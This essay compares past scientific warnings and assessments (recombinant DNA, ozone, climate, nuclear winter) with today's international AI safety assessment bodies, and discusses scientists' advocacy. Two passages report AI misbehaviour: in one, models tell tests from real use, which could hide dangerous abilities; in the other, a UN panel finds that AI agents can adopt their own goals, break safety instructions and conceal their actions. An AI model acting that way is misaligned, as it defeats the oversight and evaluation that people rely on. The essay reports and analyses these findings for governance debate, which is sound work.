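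| Warning | State of the science | Remedy | Main opponents | Rule that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA: Paul Berg and ten colleagues, 1974 | Hypothetical danger | Pause, then safer laboratories | Some biologists | US research guidelines, 1976 |
| Ozone: Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, 1974 | Sound theory, few measurements | Substitutes, easy for spray cans | Chemical companies | US spray-can ban, 1978; Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
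| Nuclear winter: Sagan and four colleagues, 1983 | Simple model, large uncertainties | Far smaller arsenals | US defence officials, some scientists | None |
| Climate change: James Hansen, 1988 | Measured warming, disputed cause | Replacing fossil fuels | Fossil-fuel companies, oil exporters | Treaty without binding cuts, 1992 |

### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a relative of bacteria that live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments of this kind. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

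About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California the following February. They grouped experiments by estimated danger and matched each group to precautions, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the country's biomedical research, issued guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

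Two years is very fast, and AI researchers could reproduce only some of the conditions that made it possible. The people who gave the warning also did the experiments, few companies had money at stake, and one agency could enforce the rules by withholding grants. But the guidelines did not bind private companies. When Congress considered laws that would have done so, many biologists lobbied against them, and none passed. Scientists who regulate themselves can also choose which dangers to consider, and the organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the main agenda.

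The National Institutes of Health began relaxing the guidelines within a few years, as experiments continued without causing the feared harm. Revising the guidelines was easier than repealing a law would have been, which is one of the better arguments for starting with rules that officials can change.

### Ozone

Molina and Rowland studied chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. They calculated that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone in two steps:

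Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Within months of publishing the theory, Rowland called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans, and Oregon passed one in 1975. The federal government waited for a National Academy of Sciences panel, which largely supported the theory in 1976, and banned most such uses in 1978. CFC manufacturers argued throughout that the evidence was too weak.

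Later Academy panels kept changing their estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose. The estimate was about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984. Anyone who followed only the latest estimate would have concluded that the danger was fading. In May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, which no model had predicted.

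An international assessment coordinated by NASA with the World Meteorological Organization and others soon gave negotiators a shared set of findings. In September 1987 they agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use by the end of the century. Researchers were still flying through the ozone hole that month to establish its cause, so governments acted before the science was settled. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had accepted the need for international limits a year earlier. It was well placed to sell substitutes, and a global rule would bind its foreign competitors.

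The treaty required regular scientific assessments, and governments used them to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. An assessment body is probably most useful once there is an agreement that governments can tighten as evidence comes in.

### Hansen and the climate panel

In June 1988, NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the world was warming and that this was not due to chance. He also linked the warming to the greenhouse effect. The testimony made front pages and turned climate change into a national political issue. Several colleagues thought he had gone further than the evidence allowed.

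The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) first met that November, but governments had been discussing such a panel since 1987, before Hansen's warning. Its first report, in 1990, was more cautious than Hansen, saying that clear detection of human-caused warming might be a decade or more away. Hansen had essentially been right, but the panel took seven years to reach a weaker version of his conclusion, reporting a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995.

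This slow process produced findings that governments found hard to disown. IPCC authors use graded terms, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%, and government delegates approve the summary line by line. The first report contributed to the 1992 climate treaty, which contained no binding cuts. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding cuts for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. Fossil-fuel emissions of carbon dioxide are now more than 60% above their 1990 level.

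### Nuclear winter

Sagan described nuclear winter in *Parade*, a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers, nearly two months before he and his colleagues published their paper in *Science*. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to lower inland temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Their model left out the oceans, which hold heat, and treated the atmosphere as a single column of air.

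In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that included some factors that Sagan's had left out. In their model, summer temperatures fell by roughly 10°C, a change that people soon called "nuclear autumn". Sagan and his colleagues published milder estimates in 1990 but still expected climate effects to threaten more people than the explosions would. A year later Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might damage harvests in Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do so, and he later listed the warning among his mistakes.

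Since 2007, Alan Robock, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, and others have found, using modern climate models, that a large nuclear war could bring freezing summers and mass starvation. Researchers still dispute how much soot would rise high enough to cause these effects. Sagan's first temperature estimates were too low, but his main claim remains plausible.

Around 300 scientists contributed to an international assessment of nuclear winter in 1985, which identified failed harvests as the greatest danger. US defence officials accepted that a nuclear winter was possible and treated it as another reason to deter war and build missile defences. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, later said the research had influenced him. Since he also had strong economic reasons to cut weapons, his recollection is only modest evidence that the research changed policy.

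### Where the pattern fails

Individual scientists drew attention faster than assessment bodies did. Rowland's campaign preceded the first Academy report by two years, and Hansen moved climate change up the agenda in an afternoon. Assessment bodies made it harder for each government to rely on whichever expert suited it and gave negotiators numbers to bargain over.

Neither individual warnings nor joint assessments predict very well whether rules will follow. Asilomar produced rules without a standing assessment body. Nuclear winter had a famous advocate and a large international assessment but produced no rules, while climate change has had the most thorough assessments of all and only weak rules. The remedy seems to matter more. Substitutes for CFCs were affordable and Asilomar's laboratory precautions were cheap, whereas giving up fossil fuels or nuclear weapons meant asking powerful countries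 to surrender wealth or security. Four famous cases can't prove this, but they suggest that a better panel won't make up for a remedy that governments consider too great a sacrifice.

For AI, outside testing and incident reports resemble Asilomar's precautions, and a joint assessment could help governments agree on how to carry them out. A ban on superintelligence is more like disarmament, because each country would have to trust its rivals to comply.

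### The two assessment bodies for AI

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Both use parts of the IPCC's model but give governments less control.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final say over the text | Authors, with governments approving the summary | Bengio as chair, with an independent writing team | 40 members acting in a personal capacity |
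| Main reports | Every six or seven years | Roughly every year | Every year, with briefs in between |
| Scope | Climate change | New risks from the most capable AI systems | Benefits and risks of non-military AI |
| Recommends policies? | No | No | No |

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in the second safety report, published in February. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. The report also says that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testing before release could miss dangerous abilities.

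The safety report brings in disagreement through the people it recruits. Its senior advisers included Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan, who opposes using extinction estimates to set policy, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the best-known survey of AI researchers. Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations reviewed a draft, as did companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No reviewer had a veto, because the writers incorporated comments only "where appropriate".

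Where the experts could not settle a question, Bengio and colleagues gave several possibilities. For example, they considered it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 would slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. This is honest, but ministers can use it to support either waiting or acting.

The UN panel relies more on consensus. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says that its members broadly agree with the text but need not endorse every point. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters at the launch on 1 July that readers were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". According to the United Nations transcript, she said that when forty people from different backgrounds have to agree, they will move towards the centre, because the most contested claims need the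 most evidence and negotiation.

If Ressa is right, the panel's findings carry more weight than one scientist's warning because they have survived objections from people with different views. But the findings may also understate the danger, as the IPCC did in 1990. The panel's members did list questions they could not answer confidently, such as how AI affects jobs, how likely terrorists are to use it to start a pandemic, and whether existing AI rules work.

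The panel works much faster than the IPCC. Its members wrote the preliminary report in about six weeks, and on 21 September they published a brief on the July break-in at Hugging Face. They concluded that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Researchers had long thought that loss of control would require a system with a bad goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said all three had now been present together outside a laboratory.

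The panel did not predict a severe loss of human control over AI, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. Its position was more careful than most of that month's public warnings and came two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

Tony Oweke, who previously negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel's quick thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The panel released the September brief as an advance, unedited version. The IPCC's long cycles are frustrating, but they give outsiders time to find mistakes.

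Oweke also questions the panel's independence from industry, because four of its forty members work mainly for large US technology companies. Excluding them would remove some of the people who know the technology best. The better safeguard is to publish their interests and keep them from leading work on their own employers.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticizes the panel for defining AI without mentioning the people who design and train it. He argues that this attempt at neutrality is political because it hides who is responsible for harm. He acknowledges that the panel elsewhere blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. His criticism therefore applies better to the definition than to the whole report, but the definition still matters because officials often copy definitions into laws.

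### Have governments used them?

Governments have discussed the two bodies' findings more than they have acted on them. The UN panel presented its report in Geneva in July 2026, at the first international meeting on AI to include all 193 UN member states. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in response, the European Union's representative stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline, while the American delegate talked about adoption and economic growth.

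At a later meeting of policy experts, several participants thought the report had helped to widen the UN's discussion of AI beyond access to include safety. Others found the Geneva talks too abstract. In the UN's consultations, governments were the only group to put help with building AI capacity first; most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues add that the panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue it advises is due to meet only once more, in May 2027. The panel may soon have no one to report to, unlike the ozone assessors, whose work fed into a treaty.

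Ministers in Britain and India support the safety report, and each wrote a foreword to the second edition. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, although its officials commented on drafts. The lack of US backing matters because most of the leading developers are American.

The clearest link between a joint assessment and a binding rule is indirect. The expert group whose advice fed into California's 2025 law drew on the first safety report to describe the risks of advanced AI. The report gave the group an agreed account of those risks that came from neither side of the dispute over the bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

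Individual warnings still got a faster reaction in September 2026. On September 16, five days before the UN panel published its brief, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the largest AI companies to discuss how to support their efforts to slow development, The Korea Times reported. This was a small step, but no government is known to have done as much in response to the brief.

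### Bengio's two roles

Bengio helps decide what governments are told about the state of the science, and he also campaigns for particular responses. In one week of September 2026, he told AFP that humanity was "losing control", Canada and Germany announced funding for his nonprofit LawZero, and the UN panel he co-chairs published its brief on loss of control.

Yoshua Bengio's supporters can argue that his combination of public warnings and work on joint assessments gives the assessments authority. Ministers answer his calls, leading researchers agree to work with him, and few people understand the technology better. Roger Pielke criticized scientists who present a political preference as a scientific finding, but Bengio states his preferences openly, and they are widely reported.

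At the July launch, an AFP journalist asked whether a panel that could not make recommendations would repeat the early history of the IPCC, which explained the science for years without much effect. Bengio defended the restriction, replying that facts and preferences differ and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He said the panel's work would become politicised if it recommended policies. He and Ressa therefore took part in policy debates outside the UN and kept those debates out of the panel's reports.

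This separation is harder to maintain in practice. Earlier in the same briefing, Bengio answered a question about urgency by describing how AI might soon speed up its own development. He called this only one plausible scenario and said he was agnostic about the timing, but he also said "my role is to raise a warning here". A reporter could not easily tell whether he was speaking as the panel's co-chair or as a campaigner. Ressa handled a similar moment better. Before urging journalists to take the issue to the public, she said she was not speaking as a chair.

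Bengio also has a stake in one of the UN panel's findings. The panel concluded that current training methods can give AI agents dangerous goals, and his organization, LawZero, is trying to build AI without goals of its own. The conclusion may well be correct, and Bengio was one of forty members. But governments that accept it have more reason to fund LawZero's work, and two have already done so.

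The IPCC faced a similar problem when critics accused its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, of promoting particular policies and having conflicts of interest. In 2010, an independent review recommended a strict conflict-of-interest policy and warned that straying into advocacy could only hurt the panel's credibility. The reviewers offered little direct evidence for that warning, and the experiments on advocacy and credibility suggest that it is too strong when the policy is popular. But none of those experiments tested advocacy by the head of an assessment body, who has to keep the trust of governments that disagree.

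The objection is stronger for the safety report than for the UN panel, because Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report but shares the leadership of the panel. He could keep campaigning while a second chair with no stake in LawZero took charge of the chapters on loss of control and technical safeguards. Reviewers could also publish their dissents. Sceptical governments would then have less reason to dismiss the findings as his opinion.

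### Should scientists advocate at all?

Climate scientists have argued about this for decades. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025), in *Advocacy*, analysed interviews with 47 people, all climate scientists except six who helped them communicate. The interviews took place in the United States and Britain between April and August 2018. The interviewees repeatedly raised two worries about advocacy and two reasons to engage in it.

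The first worry, held by some interviewees, was that scientists who campaign lose their objectivity, or at least appear to. These interviewees were often more afraid of losing their colleagues' trust than the public's, because colleagues review their papers and influence their careers. Younger scientists in particular wanted to speak out but planned to wait until they were better established.

Scientists who favour advocacy can reply that even those who stick to facts rely on values. One interviewee described a colleague who insisted that he only gave people the facts but could not explain why he had chosen those facts and that controversy. Peer review also catches some biased research, whatever its author's politics, but Messling and colleagues point out that nobody formally reviews what scientists say in public.

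The other worry was abuse of authority. An atmospheric physicist knows no more than other citizens about whether a carbon tax is fair, but listeners may assume otherwise. Interviewees had tried saying where their expertise ended, but audiences still heard them as experts because they had been invited as experts. AI researchers have the same difficulty when they move from discussing how a model behaves to discussing how a treaty should work.

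On the other side, interviewees felt a duty to warn and to correct people who misused their research. One compared a silent scientist to a doctor "not sharing with the patient that you have cancer". The comparison supports warnings better than advocacy, because a good doctor gives the diagnosis and explains the treatments but lets the patient choose. It still applies to AI to some extent, because the public can't choose well if researchers describe a danger but refuse to say which remedies might work.

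Several also argued that silence is not neutral. One had kept quiet about policy and found that people took this as support for the other side. That can happen, but campaigning is still more political than silence, because a scientist who campaigns for a bill puts a university's reputation behind it.

The interviews are better at explaining these positions than at showing how common they are, because the researchers chose participants deliberately and asked them to suggest others. They also conducted the interviews during Donald Trump's first term, soon after the marches for science, when defending science and opposing the government could easily look like the same thing.

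The philosopher Byron Hyde argues in "Science Shouldn't Be Political" that scientists should generally stay out of politics, according to Bangor University, where he is an honorary research associate. His reasoning is that science depends on public support, and people trust sound research less when it comes with a political message. He allows rare exceptions when the benefits, and the chance of achieving them, clearly outweigh the loss of trust, and he thinks the journals that endorsed Joe Biden in 2020 failed this test.

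Hyde has good evidence against the endorsements, which greatly reduced trust in *Nature* and persuaded almost nobody. But endorsing a candidate is an extreme form of political involvement, so that evidence is of little use in judging a researcher who asks for safety tests that most voters already want. A general rule against political involvement would also have discouraged Rowland, who had evidence of a serious danger and a cheap remedy to recommend.

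Hyde could answer that Rowland was one of the exceptions, and that people remember him because he turned out to be right. Deciding in advance is harder. Let *p* be the chance that speaking out prevents the harm, *B* the benefit of preventing it and *C* the cost in lost trust. Hyde's test is then roughly

*p* × *B* > *C*.

For human extinction, *B* is so large that almost any *p* passes the test. The same loophole can excuse endless false alarms, and a scientist who thinks extinction is possible could use it to justify nearly anything, including endorsing a candidate. The size of the danger is therefore not enough justification. Scientists also need a reason to think that their particular request would reduce the danger and that their involvement would help that request succeed.

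The people who make this judgement do not bear all the consequences of getting it wrong. A scientist who speaks out may gain fame or funding, while any loss of trust may also affect colleagues who stayed silent. This is a good argument for Hyde's proposal that institutions hold an ethics review before they take a political position. Requiring the same review for individuals would be riskier, because an AI company could use it to silence employees such as Coxon, and a university could use it to avoid offending a donor.
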